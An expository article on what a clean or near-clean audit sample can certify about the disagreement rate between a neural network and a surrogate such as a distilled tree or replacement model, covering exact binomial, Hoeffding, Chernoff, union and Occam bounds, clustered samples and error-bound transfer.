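# What agreement on a finite sample can certify about a surrogate model of a neural network

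## Surrogates, fidelity and two kinds of claim

A surrogate model of a neural network is a simpler model that people study or run in the network's place. Researchers build surrogates because a trained network's behaviour depends on thousands to billions of numerical weights, and nobody can follow it by going through them one at a time. A person can follow a short decision tree or a diagram of a few interacting parts. To justify trusting a surrogate, researchers usually run it and the network on the same inputs and report how often the outputs match, as a share of the inputs tested. This share is called the surrogate's fidelity.

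Such a test can support a claim about how often the two models differ on inputs of the same kind, but the claim that they never differ requires further assumptions.

A surrogate can replace a network or help people diagnose its faults. The hidden layers of a deep network represent an input through the joint activity of many units, and the effect of any one unit depends on the others in its layer. For this reason, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, did not try to interpret the units. They trained a decision tree to reproduce the network's input-output behaviour and proposed using the tree at test time, accepting some loss of accuracy in exchange for decisions that a person can trace from root to leaf. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, instead proposed that the complex model stay in use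 while a data scientist reads the extracted tree to diagnose the model's faults. A tree that replaces the network has to perform the task well, whereas one used as evidence about the network has to match its behaviour, including its faults.

A distilled decision tree applies a series of tests to the input, and its training labels come wholly or partly from the network's outputs. A circuit is a subset of the network's components that researchers propose as an explanation of one behaviour. They run it with the other components switched off or held at fixed values. A replacement model is a copy of a language model in which transcoders replace the MLP layers, the blocks between attention layers that process each position in the text separately. Transcoders are more readable components trained to approximate a layer's output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats circuits, probes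 and other explanations as surrogate models, and requires each to have a declared set of questions to answer, a class of admissible surrogates and a measure of error.

### Definitions

Write f for the target network, the one that the surrogate stands in for, and g for the surrogate. Both take an input x from a set X of possible inputs. The input distribution D is the probability distribution from which the test inputs come. For classifiers, which output a label, the disagreement set is

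E = {x in X : f(x) ≠ g(x)},

in words, all the inputs on which the network and the surrogate give different labels. Where the outputs are numbers or probabilities, exact equality is usually too much to ask, and E becomes the set of inputs on which f(x) and g(x) differ by more than a stated tolerance. The disagreement rate is

p = Pr[x ∈ E], for x drawn from D,

the probability that an input drawn from D falls in E. Fidelity, in the sense of label agreement, is 1 − p.

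E depends on f, g and the tolerance but not on D, whereas p does depend on D. Suppose X has four inputs, a, b, c and d, and the two models differ on d alone. Then E = {d} under any distribution, but the disagreement rate is 0.1% if d has a probability of 0.001 and 50% if d has a probability of 0.5. A fidelity figure is therefore incomplete unless it is reported with its distribution.

Published agreement rates for replacement models are hard to compare. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that their largest replacement for an 18-layer language model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. To exclude uninteresting tokens, they had kept only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for the replacement of a model with 0.6 billion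 parameters, on a test with 50 prompts per stage of the task. These figures don't show that the second replacement is twice as good, because the models, transcoders and prompts all differ, and excluding easy tokens probably lowers any replacement's score.

E also concerns only final outputs, so a surrogate can have a small disagreement set and still differ internally from the original model. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) built replacements from a model's own most active neurons plus a learned linear correction. These replacements matched the original model's output probabilities better than transcoders did, but reconstructed the individual layers worse.

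Nobody observes p directly, because it is a property of the whole distribution. A tester observes the fraction of n inputs on which the two models match, and uses it to estimate 1 − p. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) calls this fraction the average top-1 agreement.

### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, studied attacks in which someone tries to copy a remote model using only queries to it. They distinguished three goals for such a copy, which apply directly to surrogates.

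| Goal | What g has to achieve | Standard of comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task accuracy | Pr[g(x) = y] is high, for labelled examples (x, y) of the task | the correct label y |
| Fidelity | Pr[g(x) = f(x)] is high, for x drawn from a chosen distribution | the network's label |
| Functional equivalence | g(x) = f(x) for every x in X | the network's output, with no distribution involved |

Jagielski and colleagues rank task accuracy as the easiest of these goals, because the copy need not reproduce the original's mistakes, and functional equivalence as the hardest that is possible using only inputs and outputs. Many different sets of weights can compute the same function, so no test of outputs can show that a functionally equivalent copy has the original's weights. For example, in a network with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged),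 multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant does not change the network's outputs.

Accuracy and fidelity can differ when the network makes mistakes. Suppose there are 100 equally likely inputs, each with one correct label out of two, and the network gets 90 of them right. A surrogate that repeats all ten of the network's mistakes and adds one of its own has an accuracy of 89% and a fidelity of 99%. A second surrogate corrects eight of the ten mistakes and otherwise gives the network's label. Its fidelity is only 92%, but its accuracy is 98%, compared with the network's 90%. The eight inputs in its disagreement set account for all of that gain in accuracy.

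In general, two models must disagree on at least as large a share of inputs as the difference in their accuracy, and they can disagree only on inputs that at least one of them gets wrong. Stanton and colleagues give the example that models with 55% and 95% accuracy can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while models with 75% and 95% accuracy must agree on at least 70%. That 70% minimum would hold even if the two models were unrelated, so part of any agreement score may only reflect that both models are often right.

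The same reasoning gives bounds on fidelity when results report only accuracy. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Frosst and Hinton measured 99.21% accuracy for their network, 96.76% for the distilled tree and 94.45% for a tree that learned from the true labels alone. The network and the distilled tree therefore gave different labels on between 2.45% and 4.03% of the test images. The distilled tree is clearly the more accurate of the two trees, but as a stand-in for the network it differs on roughly one image in 25 to 40.

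Accuracy and fidelity have also moved in opposite directions in experiments. Stanton and colleagues trained a "student" network to reproduce a "teacher" of the same design on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. As they added synthetic images to the training set, the student agreed more with the teacher but became less accurate on the test set. With small training sets, the student had been more accurate than its teacher, which required disagreeing with it on some test images. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, which was considerably more accurate than the student, agreement and accuracy rose together. For language models, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, found no statistically significant correlation between students' scores on mathematical reasoning and their agreement with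 their teachers.

A surrogate can also be close to the network and poor at the task. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted a linear surrogate to a network that predicts medical insurance costs. The surrogate accounted for 92% of the variance in the network's predictions but only 67% of the variance in the actual costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for an ordinary linear regression on the data. The surrogate is a fair approximation of what the network computes, but it loses much of the network's accuracy and is a poor choice for predicting costs.

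The rest of the argument is therefore about how g relates to f, whether or not f is right, and does not use the correct labels.

### "For most inputs" and "for every input"

Two claims about that relation are in common use. The statistical claim is

Pr[f(x) ≠ g(x)] ≤ ε, for x drawn from D,

where ε is some small number: for most inputs drawn from D, the models agree. The universal claim is

f(x) = g(x) for every x in X,

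or, in the terms above, E is empty. The claims differ in their quantifier, the part of a statement that fixes how many cases it covers. One counterexample refutes the universal claim. No single counterexample refutes the statistical claim, which allows for exceptions so long as they are rare under D.

The universal claim implies the statistical one, with ε = 0 and for any distribution, but the converse is false. Let the inputs be strings of 64 bits, let D make all of them equally likely, and let f and g give different labels on exactly one string. The disagreement rate is 1 in 2⁶⁴, or about 5 in 10²⁰. A tester who drew a million random strings a second would wait nearly 600,000 years, on average, to see the models differ, though someone who knew the string could produce the disagreement immediately. The statistical claim is therefore true for almost any practical ε, even though the universal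 claim is false. E can be nonempty even when the disagreement rate is exactly zero, because D may give some inputs in X zero probability. For example, a distribution over photographs of road signs need not include images of random noise.

The word "faithful" has different meanings in different papers. In *MechRL* (2026), a paper on finding circuits in the small language model GPT-2, a circuit is "faithful" if the model's prediction barely changes when the rest of the network is patched away. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, reserve "faithful surrogate" for one that equals the original on every input in the domain of interest, and call a surrogate "empirical" if it has to agree with the original only on a finite set. They also describe an intermediate option, which requires exact equality on a restricted region, such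 as the inputs that could plausibly occur.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested a claim of this in-between kind on small image classifiers. They asked whether a circuit's output stays within a fixed tolerance of the full network's for every input in a small neighbourhood of given images. Among circuits that an algorithm had selected by checking sampled inputs only, the share that passed was 46.5% on the best of four datasets and 9.5% on the worst. So the gap between the claims is not just a logician's point. (A circuit passed only if it stayed within the tolerance throughout the neighbourhood. One that did not pass may have failed on very little of it.)

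The local replacement model, which researchers build for a single prompt, is the extreme case of agreement on a finite set. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes it, the builder runs the transcoders on that prompt, records the error each one makes, and adds the errors back in. The result behaves identically to the original model only on that prompt, because the corrections were computed from it. This agreement is no evidence about other inputs, since adding the errors back guarantees it. A match counts as evidence only on inputs that weren't used to build the surrogate.

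### Ten thousand matches

Consider a network f that assigns each input a label from a fixed set, and a surrogate g, such as a decision tree distilled from f. Once both models are final, a tester draws 10,000 fresh inputs independently from D, runs f and g on each, and finds that their labels match on all of them. A set of inputs like this, used only to compare the two models, is called an audit sample.

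The tester knows that none of these 10,000 inputs lies in E. The universal claim remains open for the rest of X, and in general no number of further queries would settle it. The audit provides better evidence for the statistical claim, because the sample came from the distribution which that claim concerns. But observing no disagreements does not show that p is zero. An audit of this size would show no disagreements about 99 times in 100 if the true disagreement rate were one in a million, and almost never if it were one in ten. The largest p that the tester cannot reasonably rule out lies between those rates.

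## What a random sample proves about the disagreement rate

Each input in the audit sample behaves like one flip of a biased coin. Because f and g are fixed before the tester draws any inputs, every draw from D lands in the disagreement set E with the same probability p, independently of the other draws. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) models a classifier's mistakes on fresh test examples the same way. The same mathematics applies to surrogates if a "mistake" means any input on which g's label differs from f's.

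### The zero-disagreement bound

If the true disagreement rate is ε, a single input shows agreement with probability 1 − ε, and n independent inputs all show agreement with probability

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For n = 10,000, the probability of finding no disagreements is 37% when the disagreement rate ε is 0.01%, 5% when ε is 0.03%, and about 1 in 22,000 when ε is 0.1%. So a clean audit would be unsurprising if the rate were 0.01% but very surprising if it were 0.1%.

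To get a bound from this, the tester chooses a small probability δ and rules out every rate at which a clean audit would have had a probability below δ. The largest rate that survives is the solution of (1 − ε)ⁿ = δ, which is

ε = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n.

The inequality holds because 1 − ε is never more than e^(−ε). The two sides are almost equal when ε is small. With δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the left side is 0.02995% and the right side is 0.02996%. The tester in the running example can therefore state with 95% confidence that f and g disagree on at most about 0.03% of inputs drawn from D, or one in 3,300. The confidence level, 1 − δ, is the probability over the draw of the audit sample that a bound obtained this way is true.

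Since ln(20) is 2.996, the 95% bound after n clean trials is very nearly 3/n. Doctors know this as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for complications they have not yet seen, when n is more than 30. If a surgeon's first 100 patients all survive an operation, the data are still compatible with a death rate of 3%.

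For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and the bound in the running example rises to 0.046%. For 99.9% confidence the 3 becomes 6.9, and the bound rises to 0.069%. The bound grows slowly with confidence because it depends on δ only through its logarithm, but halving the bound at a fixed confidence takes twice as many inputs.

### When the audit finds disagreements

In most real audits, the surrogate and the network disagree on some inputs. Suppose k of the n inputs fall in E, so the observed disagreement rate is k/n. The true rate may be higher, and three standard bounds limit how much higher.

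The simplest is Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963. The probability that the observed rate falls short of the true one by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives

p ≤ k/n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For the running example, this bound is 1.22%, about 40 times the 0.03% derived above from the same data. The formula is loose here because it adds the same margin whatever the observed rate is, so the margin has to be wide enough for the rate at which results vary most. That rate is 1/2, where the variance for a single input is 1/4. At a rate of 0.03%, the variance is only about 0.0003. If the models disagreed on about half of the 10,000 inputs, Hoeffding's margin would be reasonable (1.22 percentage points, where an exact calculation gives 0.83), but people rarely audit surrogates that bad. The ratio between the two bounds grows with more data, since Hoeffding's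 margin shrinks like 1/√n and the zero-disagreement bound shrinks like 1/n.

The Chernoff bound in its relative-entropy form adapts to the observed rate. For two probabilities q and p, define

KL(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This quantity is zero when q = p and grows as a coin of bias p becomes a worse explanation of an observed share q. For any p above k/n, the probability of seeing k or fewer disagreements is at most exp(−n · KL(k/n‖p)). The upper bound on the disagreement rate is therefore the largest p for which

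KL(k/n‖p) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n.

With no disagreements, KL(0‖p) equals −ln(1 − p), so the Chernoff expression becomes (1 − p)ⁿ, which is the exact probability of seeing no disagreements in n samples. With some disagreements, the expression is a little loose. Langford derives Hoeffding's version from this one by replacing KL(k/n‖p) with the smaller quantity 2(p − k/n)², so Hoeffding's bound does not get tighter when the observed rate is low.

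The third method skips the approximation and adds up the binomial probabilities themselves:

Pr[k or fewer disagreements] = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from 0 to k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j inputs out of n. The bound is the largest p for which this sum is at least δ. Clopper and Pearson published the method in 1934. When k = 0 the sum has only one term, and the result is the zero-disagreement bound again. For other values of k a computer has to solve for p, which was once a reason to prefer Hoeffding's formula and no longer is. As Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, points out, the answer is a quantile of a beta distribution, and most statistical packages will compute it.

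Now suppose the tester had found 50 disagreements among the 10,000 inputs, an observed rate of 0.5%. The 95% upper bounds for both versions of the audit are as follows.

| Method | 0 disagreements in 10,000 | 50 disagreements in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hoeffding | 1.22% | 1.72% |
| Chernoff, relative-entropy form | 0.030% | 0.69% |
| Exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) | 0.030% | 0.63% |

The choice of method matters less once the sample contains disagreements, but Hoeffding's bound is still nearly three times the exact one. The 50 disagreements also give a lower bound above zero, which a clean audit cannot. The exact calculation, run in the other direction, shows with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is at least 0.39%. Each bound can fail 5% of the time, so the two hold together with 90% confidence.

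Hoeffding's and Chernoff's bounds still have one advantage over the binomial formula because they apply to the average of any quantity between 0 and 1. A tester can therefore use them when measuring how far apart two models' output probabilities are, rather than just counting matching labels.

A popular fourth method fails when the sample contains no disagreements, which is the case that matters most here. People compute the observed rate and its standard deviation, treat the errors as if they followed a bell curve, and report the rate plus or minus two standard deviations. When there are no disagreements, the standard deviation is zero and so is the error bar. Kääriäinen and Langford (2005), in *A Comparison of Tight Generalization Error Bounds*, give "1.00 ± 0.0" as an example of an accuracy reported this way and call it a form of overconfidence. For a surrogate, reporting "100% agreement,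 plus or minus zero" would amount to claiming that p is exactly zero.

### Why the same agreements cannot prove more

No cleverer formula can get a 95% bound below 0.03% out of the same 10,000 agreements, and the proof takes only a few lines. Suppose that some method reports the upper bound u whenever all n inputs agree. Take any pair of models whose true disagreement rate p is greater than u. Their audit comes out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and whenever it does, the method reports a bound that is too low. A method with confidence level 1 − δ may be wrong with probability at most δ. So (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ must hold for every p above u, however close to u it is, which means that (1 − u)ⁿ ≤ δ and therefore

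u ≥ 1 − δ^(1/n).

The right-hand side is the zero-disagreement bound. The proof doesn't depend on how the method arrives at u, so it also covers methods not yet invented. Inspecting the individual inputs helps only if the tester also assumes something about f and g, because otherwise E could lie in any part of X that the sample missed.

Some methods give a lower upper bound than this, but they are less reliable. Thulin describes one based on the Jeffreys prior, a standard starting assumption in Bayesian statistics. After 10,000 agreements, its upper bound is about 0.019%. If the true disagreement rate were 0.025%, an audit of 10,000 inputs would still find no disagreements 8% of the time, and the bound would then be below the true rate. The method's "95%" holds on average over possible rates, but not for every rate.

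A similar result holds when the sample contains disagreements. For identical trials, the Clopper–Pearson bound is the tightest among upper bounds that never decrease as the number of disagreements rises. Bancal and Sekatski (2022) note this in *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability*, which mainly covers trials with unequal probabilities. According to *On construction of the smallest one-sided confidence interval* (2010), Bol'shev in 1965 and Wang in 2006 independently derived the smallest one-sided interval for a single proportion.

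Statisticians do complain that the exact bound is too cautious, partly because of its name. As *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) explains, the method is called "exact" because it uses the exact binomial distribution, and its probability of being right is at least the stated level, often more. In an audit of 10,000 inputs, the lowest possible upper bound at 95% is 0.03%, so if the true disagreement rate is below 0.03%, the reported bound is true every time. Thulin found that two-sided exact intervals are on average longer than the usual approximate ones by about 1/n, or 0.01 percentage points for 10,000 inputs. That seems a small increase when the purpose of the audit is to give other people a guarantee.

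The optimality argument also shows that a tester who finds no disagreements needs at least ln(δ)/ln(1 − ε) inputs to certify, with confidence 1 − δ, that the disagreement rate is at most ε. The last column gives the number of inputs that Hoeffding's inequality would require for the same conclusion.

| Rate to certify | Inputs needed, 95% | Inputs needed, 99% | With Hoeffding, 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
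| 10⁻² | 299 | 459 | 14,979 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 | 150 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 1.5 trillion |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |

At a thousand comparisons a second, certifying a disagreement rate of one in a million takes 50 minutes, and certifying one in a billion takes five weeks. For small classifiers, the limit is often the supply of fresh inputs from D rather than computing time. MNIST has only 70,000 images, too few to certify a rate of one in a million even if every image were reserved for the audit.

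The same arithmetic can bound the rate of other events that never occur in a sample. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies it to software that flags AI-written text. There, 2,995 human-written documents without a false alarm are enough to put the false-alarm rate below 0.1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to tests of whether AI models produce harmful output. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough to rule out a harm rate of 1%, but existing test sets are several orders of magnitude too small for rare and catastrophic harms.

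These sample sizes assume that the audit finds no disagreements, but even a surrogate whose true disagreement rate is below the target can easily produce one. Suppose a tester uses 29,956 inputs to certify a rate of at most one in ten thousand. If the true rate is half of that, the chance of finding no disagreements is only 22%. If it is a tenth, the chance is 74%. A single disagreement raises the 95% bound from 3.0/n to 4.7/n. A sensible tester therefore plans for more inputs than the minimum and allows for a few disagreements.

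### What the confidence level refers to

The 95% describes the auditing procedure. Before the tester draws the sample, the procedure has at least a 95% probability of reporting a true bound, whatever the true rate p is. The randomness comes from sampling inputs from D. Once the tester has the sample, nothing random is left, and p is a fixed number that either is at most 0.03% or isn't. The calculation therefore does not establish a 95% probability that this particular surrogate is faithful.

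The difference can be large. Suppose a laboratory audits 1,000 surrogates with 10,000 fresh inputs each. Ten of them never disagree with their networks, and the other 990 each have a true disagreement rate of 0.04%. Each of the 990 has a 1.8% chance of showing no disagreements in its audit, so about 18 of them will show none. Together with the ten perfect surrogates, that makes about 28 with a certified rate of at most 0.03%, and the certificate is false for about 18 of them, nearly two thirds. The procedure still meets its guarantee. Every surrogate with at least one disagreement gets a bound of 0.047% or higher, which is above its true rate, so only about 18 of the 1,000 bounds are false, well within the 5% allowed.

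To work out how likely it is that one particular surrogate has a low disagreement rate, the tester needs to know how common good surrogates were in the first place. In the laboratory they were one in a hundred, and this is why most of the clean results were misleading. In Bayesian statistics this starting information is the prior. A clean audit then changes the odds between two hypotheses about p by a factor that Kaur writes as

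[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ.

In the running example, ten thousand agreements reduce the odds that the disagreement rate is p₁ = 0.1% rather than p₀ = 0.05% by a factor of about 150, which should be enough for most people to decide between the two. If the rates are instead one in a million and one in two million, the same agreements change the odds by only half of one percent, so the audit should barely change anyone's beliefs about disagreements this rare.

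Using a noninformative prior does not avoid the problem, because different noninformative priors give different bounds. In the running example, a prior that treats all values of p as equally likely gives a 95% upper bound of 0.030%, and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.019%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* takes such conflicts as a reason to put real knowledge into the prior, and warns that a deliberately cautious 95% bound can backfire when a later decision treats it as an estimate. The same warning applies to an engineer deciding whether a surrogate's disagreement rate is tolerable. Over a million daily decisions, a bound of 0.03% gives a ceiling of 300 disagreements a day, but this is a poor forecast because the true number may well be zero. An informative prior needs a source, however, and for most surrogates there is no record of how earlier ones did in larger audits.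 Until there is one, it seems better to report the bound with n, k and δ so that readers can apply their own priors.

### From a disagreement bound to an error bound

A bound on disagreement can also extend a guarantee about one model to another. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) uses surrogates to prove guarantees about the accuracy of the network itself. Learning theory can bound a model's error rate from its training data, but for ordinary deep networks the bounds are usually too loose to be useful. Bazinet et al. therefore find a surrogate simple enough for a good bound, then measure how far the network departs from it.

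Write err(f) for the probability that f gives the wrong label on an input drawn from D, and err(g) for the same probability for g. Since the difference in two models' accuracy cannot exceed their disagreement rate, err(f) is at most err(g) + p. The exact binomial bound limits p, and the theorem follows: with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m unlabelled inputs,

err(f) ≤ err(g) + B(k, m, δ),

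where k is the number of those inputs on which the models disagree and B is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound. The proof makes no assumption about the architecture or training of either model. If the surrogate had earned its bound in the running example, the network's error rate would be at most 0.03 percentage points above the surrogate's. Kääriäinen and Langford had used the same inequality two decades earlier, to transfer a bound from a classifier that makes random choices to an ordinary one.

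Bazinet and colleagues tested this on a small convolutional network for MNIST and a larger one, ResNet18, for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They built surrogates in several ways. A "random coreset" surrogate trains on a random part of the labelled data, leaving the rest to test it. Pick-To-Learn chooses a small set of training examples that determines the whole model. Model compression produces a network that a short code can describe, and the PAC-Bayes method produces one that draws its weights at random from a learned distribution. For comparison, they also computed two existing bounds that apply directly to an unmodified network, one based on the size of its weights and the other on dividing the input space into regions. All the bounds hold with 99% confidence.

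| Upper bound on the network's error rate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing bound from weight sizes | 3.1 × 10⁸ % | 3.8 × 10²¹ % |
| Existing bound from regions of input space | 86.55% | 90.58% |
| Surrogate: random coreset | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Surrogate: model compression | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Surrogate: Pick-To-Learn | 3.90% | 57.13% |
| Surrogate: PAC-Bayes | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Surrogate: best coreset not chosen at random | 21.50% | 81.72% |
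| *Error actually measured on test data* | *0.50%* | *5.84%* |

The bound from weight sizes is above 100%, so it rules nothing out, and random guessing among ten classes would have an error rate of 90%. The best bounds are far below both figures but still about three times the measured error.

The bound on the network's error is loose partly because of how the theorem treats disagreement. In the model-compression experiment on CIFAR-10, the surrogate's own error bound was 20.15%, so disagreement with the network contributed the remaining 15 percentage points of the network's bound. But the network was much more accurate than the surrogate, with a test error of 5.84% against 14.95%, so on many of the inputs where they disagreed, the network must have been right and the surrogate wrong. The theorem adds all of these disagreements to the network's error bound because, without labels, it is impossible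 to tell which model was wrong.

Larger audits would not remove this slack. When Bazinet and colleagues varied the number of unlabelled MNIST images from 108 to 10,800, the bound stopped improving much after about the first thousand. By then most of the bound reflected real disagreement between the models, which a larger sample can measure more precisely but not reduce.

Labelled data can give a tighter bound on the network's error rate directly, without a surrogate. If the researchers had used the labels of those 10,800 held-out images, a network with an error rate of 0.5% would have made about 54 mistakes on them, and the exact binomial bound would have put its error rate below 0.7%. That is better than every MNIST figure obtained through a surrogate. A surrogate is worthwhile when labels are scarce and unlabelled inputs are plentiful, or when the labelled data are needed for training.

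The theorem applies most naturally when someone wants to replace one model with another. Bazinet and colleagues took two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, that classify Amazon product reviews as positive or negative, and quantized them, storing their weights with fewer bits to save memory and time. For the best 4-bit versions of both models, the disagreement bound was about 2%. The bound was tightest with 8 bits, while reducing the weights to 2 bits greatly hurt performance. The audit used well over two million reviews, so sampling uncertainty accounts for less than a tenth of a percentage point of the bound, and almost all of the 2% is disagreement that the researchers observed. The bound guarantees that the error rate of each of these 4-bit versions is within about two percentage points of the original model's. It doesn't guarantee that either the original or the quantized version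 is accurate, because the models were too large for a useful bound on their error.

In another experiment, the researchers trained the surrogate partly on the same unlabelled reviews they used to measure disagreement, which required a larger correction. For GPT-2, the measured loss was 0.010 and the resulting upper bound was 0.152, where the maximum possible loss was 0.18.

All these guarantees apply only to the distribution D that supplied the samples. The inequality err(f) ≤ err(g) + p is true under any distribution, but the experiments bounded its right-hand side only for images like those in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and reviews like those in the Amazon data. Those bounds do not apply to digits photographed at an angle or to film reviews.

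The same caution applies to a narrow part of D. Suppose one review in 5,000 is in Spanish, and a network and its surrogate disagree on every Spanish review and on no others. The disagreement rate is 0.02%, and an audit of 10,000 reviews has a 14% chance of including no Spanish ones and therefore finding no disagreements. The tester would then report an upper bound of 0.03%, which is true. But a shop in Madrid that relied on this bound would find that the two models disagree on every review its customers wrote in Spanish.

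## Conditions under which the bound holds

The 0.03% bound assumes that f and g were final before the tester drew any inputs, that the draws were independent, and that the tester chose the sample size and the test in advance. The formula uses only n, k and δ, so the same values give the same bound even when these conditions were not met.

### Fixing the surrogate before drawing the sample

Let g be a lookup table that stores the network's labels for 10,000 inputs and labels everything else "cat". Then g agrees with the network on all 10,000. If the network uses ten labels equally often and fresh inputs almost never repeat the stored ones, g disagrees with the network on about 90% of inputs from D, whereas the bound would put that rate below 0.03%.

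The error is in the first step of the proof, which uses (1 − ε)ⁿ as the probability that n random draws all miss a set E. This formula requires E to be fixed before the draws. The builder of the table made E from the inputs left over after the draws, so the table was certain to agree on the whole sample, whatever its overall disagreement rate. A distilled tree with thousands of leaves can also memorise its training inputs, though less completely, and its agreement on those inputs does not measure how much it has memorised.

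A milder version of the problem arises when a tester audits many surrogates on one sample and keeps the best. Suppose 1,000 candidate trees each disagree with the network on 0.05% of inputs, and their disagreements are unrelated. Each tree has a 0.7% chance of showing no disagreements on 10,000 inputs, so about seven will probably show none. If the tester picks one of these and reports a disagreement rate of at most 0.03%, the report is false, because the true rate is 0.05%.

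The repair is called the union bound. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. A surrogate whose disagreement rate exceeds ε has a clean audit with probability at most e^(−nε), so the probability that any such surrogate among K candidates has one is at most K·e^(−nε). Setting this equal to δ gives

ε = ln(K/δ)/n.

This bound is the earlier one with ln(K/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). For n = 10,000, the 95% bound rises from 0.030% to 0.099% with K = 1,000 candidates, and to 0.17% with a million. The bound holds for all candidates at once, so the tester may choose among the clean ones for any reason. But K has to count every candidate the tester could have picked, including those left out of the write-up. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) recommends the same correction to researchers who scan many circuits and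 report the best-looking one.

The correction matters more when data are scarce. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared 315 rules for deciding when to accept an image classifier's answer, and so tested each at a level of 0.05/315. At that level, a rule must accept at least 171 images without an error to certify an error rate of at most 5%, whereas a rule tested alone would need 59. With 250 labelled images, two of the five scoring methods could not certify 5%.

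The tester need not divide δ equally among the candidates. Suppose that, before seeing any data, the tester fixes a code that describes surrogates as strings of bits, in which no description is the beginning of another. A surrogate with an L-bit description gets the share 2^(−L) of δ. These shares add up to at most one even when the code covers infinitely many surrogates, and the bound for a surrogate with no disagreements becomes

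ε = (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n.

Langford calls the general form the Occam's razor bound. Because it covers every surrogate the code can describe, the builder may fit g to the audit sample itself. The bound loosens as the description of g gets longer. With 10,000 inputs, a tree that takes 100 bits to describe has a bound of 0.72%, and one that takes 1,000 bits has a bound of 7.0%. The lookup table needs more than 33,000 bits for its labels alone, which puts its bound above 100%.

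Bazinet and colleagues used a correction of this kind when they distilled surrogates on the same reviews that measured disagreement. They kept a pretrained model's weights frozen, so the code had to describe only a small add-on of about two kilobytes, or 16,000 bits. By the formula above, a description of that length gives a useless bound with 10,000 inputs but a bound of about 0.55% with two million. The description length also counted twice, once in bounding the surrogate's own error and once in bounding its disagreement with the network, so their search favoured short descriptions over close matches. Where fresh inputs are easy to get, it is better to finish the surrogate first and then draw a new sample, which brings the bound back to 0.03%.

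### Independent draws

Language-model audits often count tokens, but tokens from the same document are not independent. A surrogate may fail throughout a chemistry paper and nowhere in a cookbook. The 10,000 inputs might be 500 tokens from each of 20 documents. If the surrogate always either matched the network on a whole document or failed on all of it, the audit would contain only 20 independent observations, and the 95% bound would be 14%.

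Most cases are less extreme. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate. As *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains, for clusters of m observations it is approximately

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ, the intra-class correlation, is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If ρ is zero, nothing is lost. If ρ is one, each cluster counts as a single observation, a limit that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes for reading tests with several questions about one passage.

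Even a weak correlation can greatly reduce the effective sample size when clusters are large. In Kaur's example, with 25 prompts per template and ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size is 29% of the nominal one. Measured correlations can be higher. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, ρ was 0.258 with 20 responses to each prompt, so 2,400 responses were equivalent to 407 independent ones.

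Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size into the exact binomial formula, because the formula requires a whole number of independent trials and the design effect is only an approximation for variances. A beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own disagreement rate, represents the dependence directly. For a clean audit of 10,000 prompts, 25 from each of 400 templates, the 95% bounds are as follows.

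| Treatment of the templates | Upper bound on the disagreement rate |
| --- | --- |
| Ignore them | 0.030% |
| Beta-binomial model, ρ = 0.1 | 0.061% |
| Effective sample size in the exact formula, ρ = 0.1 | 0.10% |
| Count each template as one observation | 0.75% |

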